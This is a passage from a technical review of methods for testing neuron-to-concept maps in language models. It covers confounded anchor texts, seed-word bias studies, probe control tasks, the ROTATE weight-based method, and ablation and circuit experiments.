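Matched contrasts remove the confounds that the author thought of. They can still contain formal language, because it biases the ray only if it is more common in the anchors than in the contrasts, or the reverse. If 75% of the anchors and 25% of the contrasts are formal, the confound has half its full length, and the cosine with the true direction rises to 0.89.

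### Anchors that contain only the confound

The most direct test for a suspected confound is to write texts that have it but lack the concept, and others that have the concept but lack the confound. For *law*, these could be formal letters about gardening and casual questions about whether a landlord can keep a deposit. In the example above, the readings along the ray, relative to casual texts that have nothing to do with law, would be:

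| Text | Biased ray | Correct ray |
|---|---|---|
| Formal and legal (the original anchors) | 11.3 | 8 |
| Casual and legal | 5.7 | 8 |
| Formal, not legal | 5.7 | 0 |

The researcher can also use the new texts to correct the ray. This involves computing a ray q for the confound from formal and casual texts unrelated to law, then removing the part of the difference of means that lies along q, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with directions from neutral texts. Here this leaves only the part of length 8 that belongs to *law*. But if the formal texts include tenancy rules, q contains some *law*, and the correction removes part of the concept. Researchers also can't use the test to find a confound that nobody suspects.

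### Anchors that recover a word

If every *law* anchor contains the word "law", the ray may respond to "Newton's second law" and miss "The jury acquitted her". Researchers who measure social bias in word embeddings have long faced this problem, because they define concepts with short lists of seed words. The direction in the Word Embedding Association Test (Caliskan et al., 2017) is the difference between the mean vectors of two seed sets, which is the same formula a ray uses.

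In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers to find out where the seeds came from. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier bias research. Some seeds had a stereotype built in. One set for "unpleasant" included "divorce", "jail" and "poverty", and one for "domestic work" included "mom".

The choice of seed words can change the result. Antoniak and Mimno took six published sets of words for women and measured how close each was to a vector for unpleasantness. The results were similar across the six sets in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, but varied widely in embeddings trained on reviews of history and biography. They varied similarly in a model trained on Google News. A researcher who used only one set could not have detected this variation.

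Antoniak and Mimno also measured whether a direction separates the seeds used to define it. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction and took the difference between the mean ranks of the two seed sets, scaled from 0 to 1. One pair of female and male lists scored 0.909. Another pair, which included "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" on the female side, scored 0.375. Two lists of names meant to be typical of Black and white people scored 0.050, and both contained "harris" and "robinson". The same calculation is a quick first check on any ray computed from single words.

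*[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a reproduction study, groups the claimed causes of instability into three: how the seeds are ordered and paired, which seeds are chosen, and how similar they are in meaning. Pairing doesn't affect a difference of means, but similarity matters a lot. If anchors and contrasts are so close in meaning that the true difference has length 4 instead of 8, a confound of length 4 lowers the cosine to 0.71.

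Using sentences instead of single words as anchors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Barenholtz found that even when a story never names its emotion, the remaining words can give it away. The researcher should therefore test the ray on legal texts that share no content words with the anchors, and on texts that use the anchors' words in other senses.

### Concepts that overlap

Some rays overlap because the model represents the concepts in overlapping directions, and no change of anchors will separate them. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, measured how common this is for 28 axes, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in the embedding tables of several model families. For each axis, they took ten differences between antonyms, scaled each difference to length 1, and averaged them.

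In Gemma-3-12B, many pairs of axes were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. These overlaps followed human associations. In a survey, 1,750 people had rated words on the same scales, and the higher the correlation between two scales, the higher the cosine between their axes tended to be (r = 0.76). When Kozlowski and colleagues placed 301 words on all 28 axes, three principal components captured 40 to 55% of the variance, compared with an expected 11% or so for perpendicular axes. The strongest component ran from bad to good.

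They then shifted words along one axis and measured the effect on the others. They moved a word's embedding by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms it associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards *beautiful* also made the model more likely to associate it with *kind*. Across pairs of axes, the side effect grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between them. It averaged about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model and was smaller but still clear in the two larger ones.

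Whitening, which rescales the space so that it varies equally in all directions, could reduce the overlap between the axes. But it also lowered the correlation between the words' positions and the human ratings by about 20%, which Kozlowski and colleagues interpret as a sign that the overlap carries meaning. This seems right for these axes, which run between opposites in the table of starting vectors, but one-way rays in a middle layer may overlap more or less.

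Overlap between rays in a neuron-to-ray map can come from the model or from the anchors. Suppose most *kind* anchors also describe something beautiful, and the contrasts describe cruelty in ugly places. The *kind* ray would then contain *beautiful* even if the model represented the two separately. To distinguish these causes, the researcher can write equal numbers of texts for each combination: kind and beautiful, kind and ugly, cruel and beautiful, cruel and ugly. This balances beauty across the *kind* contrast and kindness across the *beautiful* contrast. Any remaining overlap is more likely to come from the model, and the map should keep it.

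An overlap of 0.3 seldom changes a label by itself, because a neuron that writes exactly along *kind* would have only 9% of its energy along *beautiful*. But it would still move the output 0.3 units towards *beautiful* for every unit towards *kind*, and many such neurons together can produce a large reading on *beautiful* even though none of them represents it.

### Concepts missing from the list

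The map can be wrong even with faultless anchors if a neuron writes a concept that isn't on the list. Suppose a neuron writes *insurance*, and its write vector has cosines of 0.25 with *law*, 0.1 with *medicine* and 0.02 with *anger*. The neuron gets a clear *law* label, with a share of 86%, although the three rays together hold only about 7% of the write vector's energy if they are perpendicular.

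An explicit "other" class prevents some of these errors, but only if a neuron needs well above a chance share of its energy in the rays to stay out of it. Three random directions in 4,096 dimensions hold 0.07% of a vector's energy on average. The rays hold a hundred times that share of the *insurance* neuron's energy, so it would keep its label if the threshold were set at chance.

Decoy rays work better. The researcher writes anchors for perhaps fifty concepts outside the list, in the same style as the real ones, and assigns a neuron to "other" if one of these decoys gets the largest share. An *insurance* decoy with a cosine of 0.7 to the write vector would get 87% of the neuron's shares, and *law* would get 11%. The best decoys are closely related to the listed concepts, such as *business* and *politics* for *law*. If adding decoys moves half of the *law* neurons to "other", the label mostly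 meant that *law* was the nearest available ray. Decoys can't cover everything a model represents, so neurons that keep their labels may still serve a concept that has no anchors.

### Test texts that resemble the anchors

Suppose a neuron responds to lists of any kind. In legal documents, it will respond most strongly to lists of statutes and clauses. A researcher who reads only those documents will conclude that it is a *law* neuron, and new legal documents will seem to confirm this. But the neuron would also respond to lists of ingredients in a cookbook.

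Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) documented errors of this kind in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Individual neurons in BERT seemed to encode a single, simple concept but in fact encoded something far more complex. The same neuron would seem to stand for one concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another. The effect also occurred for linear combinations of activations, so using a direction instead of a neuron does not avoid the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to common text datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

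Anchor texts cover an even narrower range of text. One safeguard is to take several unrelated collections, such as fiction, news and forum posts, find the texts in each with the highest readings on a ray, and ask someone who hasn't seen the label to describe each group. If the descriptions differ between collections, the label describes the anchors better than the ray. The sample should also include texts with moderate readings, since the texts with the most extreme readings are often the most alike.

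### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Another long-standing worry is that a classifier may learn a task by itself, whatever the model represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising which word has which. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control:

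| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe predicted random tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors make parts of speech easy to read. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to read.

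*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the control's assumption that the vectors cannot encode random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags and would have counted as the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection is strong because the random tags depend on the word, and the vectors do contain the word's identity. Selectivity is still a common baseline, however, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

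A simpler control shuffles the labels among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and averaged the results. For regression tasks, it reports how much of the control's error the real probe removes:

1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

So if the error is 0.5 with shuffled labels and 0.1 with real ones, the probe removes 80% of it.

Plain shuffling of the labels can show that a ray reflects more than noise, but it cannot detect a confound. It breaks the labels' link to formal style as thoroughly as their link to law, so a ray for formal style would outperform its shuffled versions just as easily as a ray for *law*.

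The remedy is to shuffle labels only among texts that share the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer in a patching experiment, which copies a state into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUC than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used information besides position.

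Suppose 80 of 100 anchor texts are questions, but only 20 of 100 contrast texts are. A ray that detects only questions would classify 80% of the texts correctly. If the researcher shuffles the anchor and contrast labels across all the texts, the control scores about 50%, and the ray looks 30 points better than chance. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels separately within questions and within statements, a question detector still scores 80% on the shuffled labels, so the ray no longer looks better than chance.

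If all the anchors are questions and none of the contrasts are, shuffling within each group changes nothing. This shows that no analysis of those texts can separate the concept from the question format, so the researcher has to write new texts.

### Leaving out topics and changing authors

Some confounds affect only part of an anchor set. For example, a *law* set might have equal numbers of texts on five topics, one of them lawsuits against hospitals. Suppose the legal difference again has length 8, but the hospital texts are also shifted by 20 along *medicine*. This shifts the mean of the whole set by 4 along *medicine*, and the ray's cosine with the true direction is 0.89.

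To find which topic is biasing the ray, the researcher recomputes it five times, leaving out one topic each time, and compares each result with the full ray. Leaving out the hospital texts gives a cosine of 0.89, while leaving out any other topic gives more than 0.99. The omitted texts can also be used to test the ray computed without them. However, this method can't detect a bias that all five topics share, such as a formal style, because it remains whichever topic is left out.

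Comparing rays from different authors' anchors can reveal a confound that one author puts into every text. If two authors each add a confound of length 8, and the confounds are at right angles, their rays will have a cosine of only 0.5, even with unlimited anchors. Each ray's cosine with the true direction is the square root of that, 0.71. Taking the square root works whenever the confounds are unrelated and about equally large, once the researcher has corrected for sampling noise.

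Averaging over m such authors gives a cosine with the true direction of

1 / √(1 + 1/m)

which is 0.82 for two authors, 0.91 for five and 0.95 for ten. Further anchors by one author would leave it at 0.71. Ten authors with 50 anchors each are therefore a much better investment than one author with 500, provided that they really work independently. Two people who prompt the same language model for anchors, or who borrow from the same published list, may share a confound. Their close agreement would then be misleading.

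### A comparison without anchors: ROTATE

All of these tests depend on texts that somebody chose. Sparse autoencoders need no anchors, but they learn their directions from a sample of text. ROTATE (Avrahamy et al.) uses only the model's weights, so neither anchors nor a biased sample can affect the directions it finds. It splits a neuron's weight vector w into parts called vocabulary channels.

The method starts by multiplying w by the unembedding table U, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. It then measures the kurtosis of these scores:

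Kurt(z) = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

where z is the list of scores, μ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. The value is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close together, which is what one would expect of a vector with a single meaning. As evidence, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that earlier work had tied to one concept. Their median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

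ROTATE then searches for a vector v of the same length as w, close to it in direction but with a higher kurtosis. It minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term rewards kurtosis and the rest penalises moving away from w, with λ setting the balance. To keep the length fixed, v is a reflection of w:

v = w (I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²)

so the search only has to find the vector h. Once it has a channel, the method masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again from w, 50 times in all. The masking is essential, because repeated searches without it kept finding nearly the same channel.

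For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-2B promotes words such as "negative" and "positive" when its activation is positive, and "until", "wait" and "wasn't" when its activation is negative. A map would need to split it into two half-neurons.

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write sentences to match. These sentences activated the neuron significantly more than neutral sentences did in 46 to 71% of cases, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25% for a random baseline. They also fed write vectors into the model as if they were tokens and collected the words it produced. Removing a channel from the write vector cut the frequency of that channel's own tokens by 87 to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24%. Across four runs from different random starting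 points, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

Avrahamy and colleagues combined ROTATE's channels into descriptions of whole neurons and compared these with descriptions based on the neurons' most activating texts and top vocabulary tokens. The two kinds of description did almost equally well on the most activating texts from the same collection, but ROTATE's had a clearer advantage on texts with moderate activation and on texts from a different collection. This bears on the interpretability illusion, because a description based on one kind of text apparently fits that kind best.

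To check a *law* list, the researcher can run ROTATE on the write vectors of the listed neurons and count how many have a channel of legal words. The same count for random neurons from the layer provides a baseline, which is needed because each neuron gets dozens of channels and a few may contain legal words by chance. If the channels on the *law* list contain mostly "hereby" and "pursuant", the anchors were probably too formal. ROTATE takes less than half an hour to process 100 neurons in one layer on a single H100 GPU, and about 6.7 hours for a full layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

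ROTATE is also biased, because it finds only directions that line up with the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that it excludes neurons that regulate the model's confidence or track position. It may also miss concepts with no token of their own.

The channel labels also need caution. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200, with a median rank of about 122,000 out of 256,000. Tokens picked at random would have nearly the same median rank, so the case for the labels depends on the behavioural tests, although Avrahamy and colleagues see the ranks as proof that ROTATE finds tokens a direct reading of the weights would miss. When ROTATE and the map disagree about a neuron, either may be wrong, so that neuron is worth examining more closely.

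### Training a concept into a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of *law* in an ordinary model, so none of these tests can measure a ray's error directly. One possible solution is to train a model where a concept's direction is known in advance. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) did this for the colour red. Part of the motivation was a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that steering vectors often succeed because of spurious correlations.

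They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on colours. The compressed form z had four numbers, scaled to length 1. For examples labelled *red*, training added the penalty

1 − z·v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

which pulls them towards the first axis. A separate penalty kept different colours from crowding together. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training samples had a *red* label in each run, yet all 60 runs produced the intended arrangement.

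Removing the component along v raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, while lime and purple were unaffected. Replacing red with mid-grey would give an error of 0.25, so the red was essentially gone. Deleting the axis from the network's weights was less precise, because it damaged cyan as much as red. Cyan is the opposite of red and may have been at the other end of the same axis. In a second design with five numbers, Fraser and Wielopolski added penalties that pushed all samples away from the red axis, except where the labels pulled them back. Deleting the axis then raised the error for red to 0.34 and left cyan intact. These figures are for the most selective models among the best of each set of 60 runs, so a typical run would do worse.

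A later experiment placed red along a chosen direction in the residual stream of a small transformer that completes equations such as "red + blue = purple", with little change in accuracy. Colours are much simpler than language, but if the same could be done for *law* in a small language model, a researcher could write deliberately flawed anchors, compute the ray, and measure its cosine with the known direction. Repeating this with different flaws would show which detection tests catch which errors.

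The accuracy of the known direction depends on the training labels. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest labelling whole passages of text, for example by using information about their source. If the *law* passages all came from court websites, training would put formal style into the "true" direction too. They also warn that a transformer might bypass the anchored direction through its residual connections, in which case a ray could describe the model correctly and still differ from v. A direction imposed by training may also be cleaner than one that a model develops by itself, so a procedure that succeeds on a model trained this way could fail on an ordinary one.

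### The case for fixed anchors

Dropping anchors and letting a method find its own directions doesn't rule out bias. Someone still has to name those directions, usually after reading the texts or tokens that score highest on them, and that reading can be biased. Researchers who publish an anchor set at least specify in advance what *law* is supposed to mean, and others can inspect the set, criticise it and find texts for which it fails. Using the same set for different models also makes their maps easier to compare, because a difference between them can't come from a change of anchors.

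Fixed anchors don't guarantee a fixed bias, which weakens the argument from comparability. Suppose legal content has length 8 in two models, but formal style has length 2 in one and 8 in the other. The same anchors then give rays with cosines of 0.97 and 0.71 to the true direction. The second model's *law* list would include many neurons for formal style, and a researcher might conclude that this model uses more neurons for law. The same problem occurred in practice with Antoniak and Mimno's six seed sets, which agreed in one collection of reviews and disagreed in another.

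It is better to use several fixed anchor sets written by different authors, and to report a difference between models only when it appears with every set. The published package should include the texts that contain only the confound, so that anyone can measure the bias in a new model before trusting its map.

Researchers also have to finalize the anchors before anyone looks at the map. If they keep rewriting the anchors until the neurons look sensible, the map will reflect their expectations. If the anchors fail a test and need revising, the revised anchors have to be tested on new texts, because the old ones have already influenced the wording.

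## Testing the map by intervening on neurons

A ray can pass every test so far and still have no effect on what the model writes. Those tests show that a researcher can read the concept from the activations, but not that the later layers use it. Suppose legal content raises two coordinates of the residual stream equally, and the later layers respond only to the first. The *law* ray is then (0.71, 0.71). A neuron that writes only along the second coordinate has half its energy along the ray, so the map may well list it under *law*, even though switching it off would not change what the model writes.

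To find out which neurons matter, the researcher has to change their activations while the model runs and measure what happens to its predictions.

### The ablation protocol

Researchers call switching off part of a model ablation. For a neuron-to-ray map, the test has four steps:

1. Fix the list of neurons assigned to one ray, say *law*. Collect new texts about law, new texts for the other concepts, and a sample of ordinary text.
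2. Compute each listed neuron's mean activation ā_i over ordinary text. Run the test texts with every listed neuron held at its mean on every token. The layer output then changes by the sum of (ā_i − a_i(t)) w_i over the listed neurons.
3. Measure how much the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the correct next token) rises on the *law* texts, on the other concepts and on ordinary text.
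4. Repeat this with perhaps a hundred random sets of neurons from the same layer, matched in number and energy.

The test has to focus on tokens that depend on the concept. For example, predicting "guilty" after "The jury found the defendant" takes some knowledge of law. An average over all tokens would hide the effect, because it would include many tokens, such as commas and the "the" after "found", that don't require this knowledge. The researcher can also compare the model's scores for a right and a wrong word, such as "guilty" and "hungry". The difference between them stays the same if the ablation lowers all scores by the same amount.

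Ablation to the mean removes only a neuron's deviation from its mean activation, so the energy to match when choosing random neurons is (a_i − ā_i)² ‖w_i‖², measured on the *law* texts. Otherwise the random neurons might hardly respond to those texts, and any active neurons would look important by comparison.

Random control neurons can have a much smaller effect as a group than the assigned neurons, even when they are well matched individually. Suppose 100 assigned neurons each change the output by a vector of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.3 with the *law* ray. Along the ray, the changes add up to a length of 30, which is an energy (squared length) of 900. The remaining parts add about 91 if they point in unrelated directions, for a total of about 991. A hundred random neurons with the same individual energies would change the output by a total energy of only about 100. A second control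 would therefore be useful, such as the neurons assigned to another ray, or a random vector as long as the assigned neurons' combined change.

### Zeroing, averaging and compensation

Setting the neurons to zero is simpler than replacing their activations with the mean, but it also removes their average activation. If a neuron has an activation of 3 on every text, zeroing it removes a constant that the later layers always receive, which could disrupt the model even though the neuron carries no information about the current token. Mean replacement leaves such a neuron unchanged. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that zeroing may produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

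The mean can be an unnatural value too. A neuron that is at 0 on 99% of tokens and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 0.1, which it never takes. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* tested both methods on 30% of the coordinates of Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream near the output, and mean replacement did more damage. Zeroing the coordinates raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text by about 4.6 to 5.8 points, from a baseline of 7.0. Replacing them with their Wikipedia means raised it by 6.9 to 23.3 points.

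This may be because zeroing large coordinates makes the next normalisation enlarge the others, while large fixed values keep the others small. These coordinates are not MLP neurons, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to report both versions.

A small effect doesn't prove that the neurons are unimportant, because other neurons may compensate. If two neurons each write enough *law* for the later layers, switching off either one changes little. Later layers may also rebuild the concept from earlier tokens. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) reports what looks like an example in Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers. Disrupting a concept's pattern at layer 48 had no effect, but disrupting it at layer 60 made the model less likely to produce the concept's words. The concept was about equally easy to detect at both layers (AUC 0.91 and 0.90).

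To check for compensation, the researcher can repeat the ablation while holding all later MLP neurons at their original activations, so that they cannot respond to the change. If the effect is much larger than before, the later neurons were compensating. Switching off larger groups of neurons helps find substitutes within the same layer.

### Reading the results

The main results fit in a two-by-two table. The figures here are invented and show the rise in loss:

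| Neurons switched off | *Law* texts | *Medicine* texts |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to *law* | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Matched random neurons | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Ablating the assigned neurons raises the loss by 0.36 more on *law* than on *medicine*, while for random neurons the gap is 0.01. Subtracting the second gap from the first corrects for any general tendency of ablation to disturb legal texts more than medical ones, and leaves a specific effect of 0.35.

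Other patterns call for other readings:

| Where the loss rises | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Assigned neurons on *law* only | The model uses these neurons for *law*, as the map predicts |
| Assigned neurons on both concepts | The neurons matter, but for more than *law* |
| All four cells | The ablation does general damage |
| Both sets of neurons, on *law* only | Legal predictions are easy to disrupt, whichever neurons are off |
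| Assigned neurons on *medicine* only | The label is probably wrong |
| Nowhere | The model doesn't use the neurons, others compensate, or the texts don't require the concept |

If the loss on *law* falls, the neurons were probably suppressing the concept. The result on ordinary text helps interpret the second row of the table, because disabling neurons that serve both *law* and *medicine* should raise the loss on recipes less than disabling neurons the model needs for everything.

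NEAT's ablation of "hate" neurons filled only the top left cell.

### One neuron, several activation ranges

Side effects often occur because the same neuron serves several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined this in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, treating each coordinate of the hidden state as a neuron. For each class of text, it ranked the neurons by mean absolute activation and took the top 30%. In GPT-2, the lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random lists of that size would overlap by about 30%. Some of this overlap comes from the ranking method, because a neuron with a large activation on every text gets onto every list.

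For a single concept, a neuron's activations roughly follow a bell curve. In Llama, the average skewness was close to 0 and the average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0 (a bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3). In science and technology news, for example, one neuron's activation was average for stories about microprocessors, higher for technology stories that involved business, such as subscription plans, and lower for stories that touched on sport or world affairs.

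Concepts with bell-shaped distributions can still have overlapping ranges, and the amount of overlap varied greatly. On the 14 topics of DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, 86% of the pairwise comparisons in BERT had an overlap below 25%. On six emotions in Llama, only 4% had an overlap below 25%, and 42% had an overlap above 75%.

The proposed method, NeuronLens, gives each concept the range

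μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on that concept. If these are 4 and 0.8 for *law*, the range runs from 2 to 6. NeuronLens zeroes the neuron only when its activation falls inside this range. An activation of 1 on a recipe stays as it is, but an activation of 3 on a medical text becomes zero.

The experiments switched off half the neurons in GPT-2, which had been fine-tuned for each task, and 30% in Llama. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

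| Model and task | Target: whole neurons | Target: ranges | Other concepts: whole neurons | Other concepts: ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
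| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Intervening on ranges damaged the target almost as much as intervening on whole neurons, and damaged the other concepts less. It also raised Llama's perplexity to only about 8, compared with about 12 for whole neurons. But GPT-2's confidence on the other news topics fell more with ranges (22.3 points, against 16.3 for whole neurons). In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other concepts, but accuracy on the target fell by at most 29 points.

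The ablation is fairly specific to the target in GPT-2, particularly with ranges, but in Llama it mostly does general damage. Switching off whole neurons in Llama for one DBPedia topic left about 9% accuracy on the other topics, close to the 7% expected from guessing among 14 topics. Using ranges left 34%, which is better but still poor. The large overlaps between concepts in Llama probably explain much of the damage.

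Part of the advantage may come from changing fewer activations. A useful control would zero random ranges that contain the same number of activations, of the same size.

The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. Switching off 20% of GPT-2's neurons for each emotion lowered the scores for the other emotions by 82 to 87 points in layer 3, but by only 6 points on average in layer 12, the last layer. A map of an early layer could therefore fail the ablation test for reasons largely unrelated to its labels.

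Activation ranges would add useful detail to a neuron-to-ray map, but they describe the neuron's response, not its ray. An MLP neuron writes in the same direction at an activation of 1 as at 5, and the direction reverses only if the activation changes sign. A different range may still indicate a different concept in the text.

### Circuits with a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues use the MLP's hidden units as neurons, as a neuron-to-ray map does. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of components that can carry out a task almost as well as the whole model. Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately.

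The researchers' main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to choose the neurons, and 40 further pairs to test them. They ranked the neurons with RelP, which uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer. They then left the highest-ranked neurons unchanged and set the others to their mean activations.

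Let m be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit is

(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its mean. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit switched off and the rest left on, so 0 is the best result. For example, if m is 4 for the full model, 0 with nothing, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it, the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.05.

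About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. The circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons, because a neuron is counted separately at each token position. With integrated gradients, the ranking method used in earlier work, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse autoencoder features did. Ranking with RelP instead removed this difference.

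The second task used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. From these, the researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

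This is encouraging for a map whose rows are neurons, because it shows that short lists of neurons can control a behaviour. But in the Dallas experiment, the groups of neurons were chosen by their descriptions and a multiplier was chosen for each group, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with matched neurons would be.

A circuit also selects neurons by their effect on an answer, whereas the map assigns them by the direction they write, so the labels can look quite different. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". A table with a *Texas* ray might include the Houston neuron and miss the "un" neuron. The 23 neurons also span many layers, from the first to the last, so a map of one layer would cover only a fraction of them.

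The two measures are still useful for a map. The researcher can hold every neuron in a layer at its mean activation, restore only the *law* neurons, and see how much of the model's performance on *law* returns. If only 10% returns, the list of *law* neurons is missing most of what that layer contributes to the concept, even if switching those neurons off has a clear effect.

### Sign patterns and coalitions of neurons

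*Bag of Dims* describes a much more distributed representation. Nalagatla keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the residual stream. A feature is a set of coordinates that usually have particular signs on words from one category. For example, if animal words tend to make coordinate 47 positive and coordinate 203 negative, a new word scores higher on *animal* the more of these signs it shares.

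To find the patterns, Nalagatla ran each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself and used 50 anchor tokens for each of 175 categories. The patterns detected their categories with average AUCs of 0.975 to 0.993 in four language models. Each pattern applies to only one layer, because the coordinates used for a category change from layer to layer.

Nalagatla then reversed the signs of a category's coordinates near the model's output while it ran, keeping their sizes. In five categories per model, the average score of the category's words fell by 10 to 14 in Qwen 3.5-4B and by 5 to 24 across all four models. Three controls had almost no effect:

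- **Forcing the same coordinates to their expected signs.** Most of them already have those signs, so this control changes very little.
- **Reversing equally many random coordinates.** This matches the number of coordinates but not their energy, and the coordinates in a pattern tend to be large.
- **Reversing another category's coordinates, leaving out any shared ones.** This is a better test of specificity, but leaving out the shared coordinates makes the set smaller. Reversals had no effect until they covered roughly 200 to 500 coordinates, so a smaller set might do nothing for that reason alone.

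In Gemma 3-4B, the reversal came after the last layer, so it could not affect any layer's computation. The drop therefore shows that the coordinates contribute to the scores of those words, but not that the model computes with the pattern.

To find the neurons that write these patterns, Nalagatla also took 1,500 features found without labels and compared each feature's pattern with the signs of every neuron's write vector. Few features had a match above 70%: 88 of the 1,500 in Qwen 3.5-4B, 27 in Gemma and 3 in Mistral 7B. Random and shuffled weights produced no matches that strong, so the matches are probably a product of training.

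The other features appeared to depend on groups of neurons. Nalagatla ranked the neurons by how well they matched a pattern, then determined the sign of each coordinate by a vote among the top 200. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the resulting signs matched a median of 79% of the pattern, compared with 58% for the best single neuron.

The random-weight control covers single neurons but not coalitions, and a rough calculation shows that a coalition could match most of a pattern by chance. A typical pattern in Qwen has about 900 coordinates, and the layer has 9,216 neurons. If all their signs were random, a neuron would match half of the pattern on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The best 200 would average about 54%. Voting amplifies this small advantage, because each coordinate would have on average about 108 votes for the right sign and 92 for the wrong one. Chance variation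 would reverse some of these majorities, but the vote would still be right on about 87% of coordinates.

Random weights could therefore exceed the trained model's 79%. Neurons in a trained model may be correlated, which would weaken the vote, but the published figure is not evidence that training produced the coalitions.

It is still plausible that many neurons jointly write a concept. If so, hard labels would miss most of those neurons, so the map should keep small soft shares and test large groups. Each group should be compared with a baseline made by running the same selection procedure on random write vectors.

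### Directions whose effect depends on the context

Even a well-chosen direction may promote a concept in one sentence and not in the next. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting a direction's effect into three factors. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector v to an activation. Let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the scores of all vocabulary tokens, and let q be a list with 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The probability of the concept's tokens then changes by approximately

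σ(Jv) × σ(q) × corr(q, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

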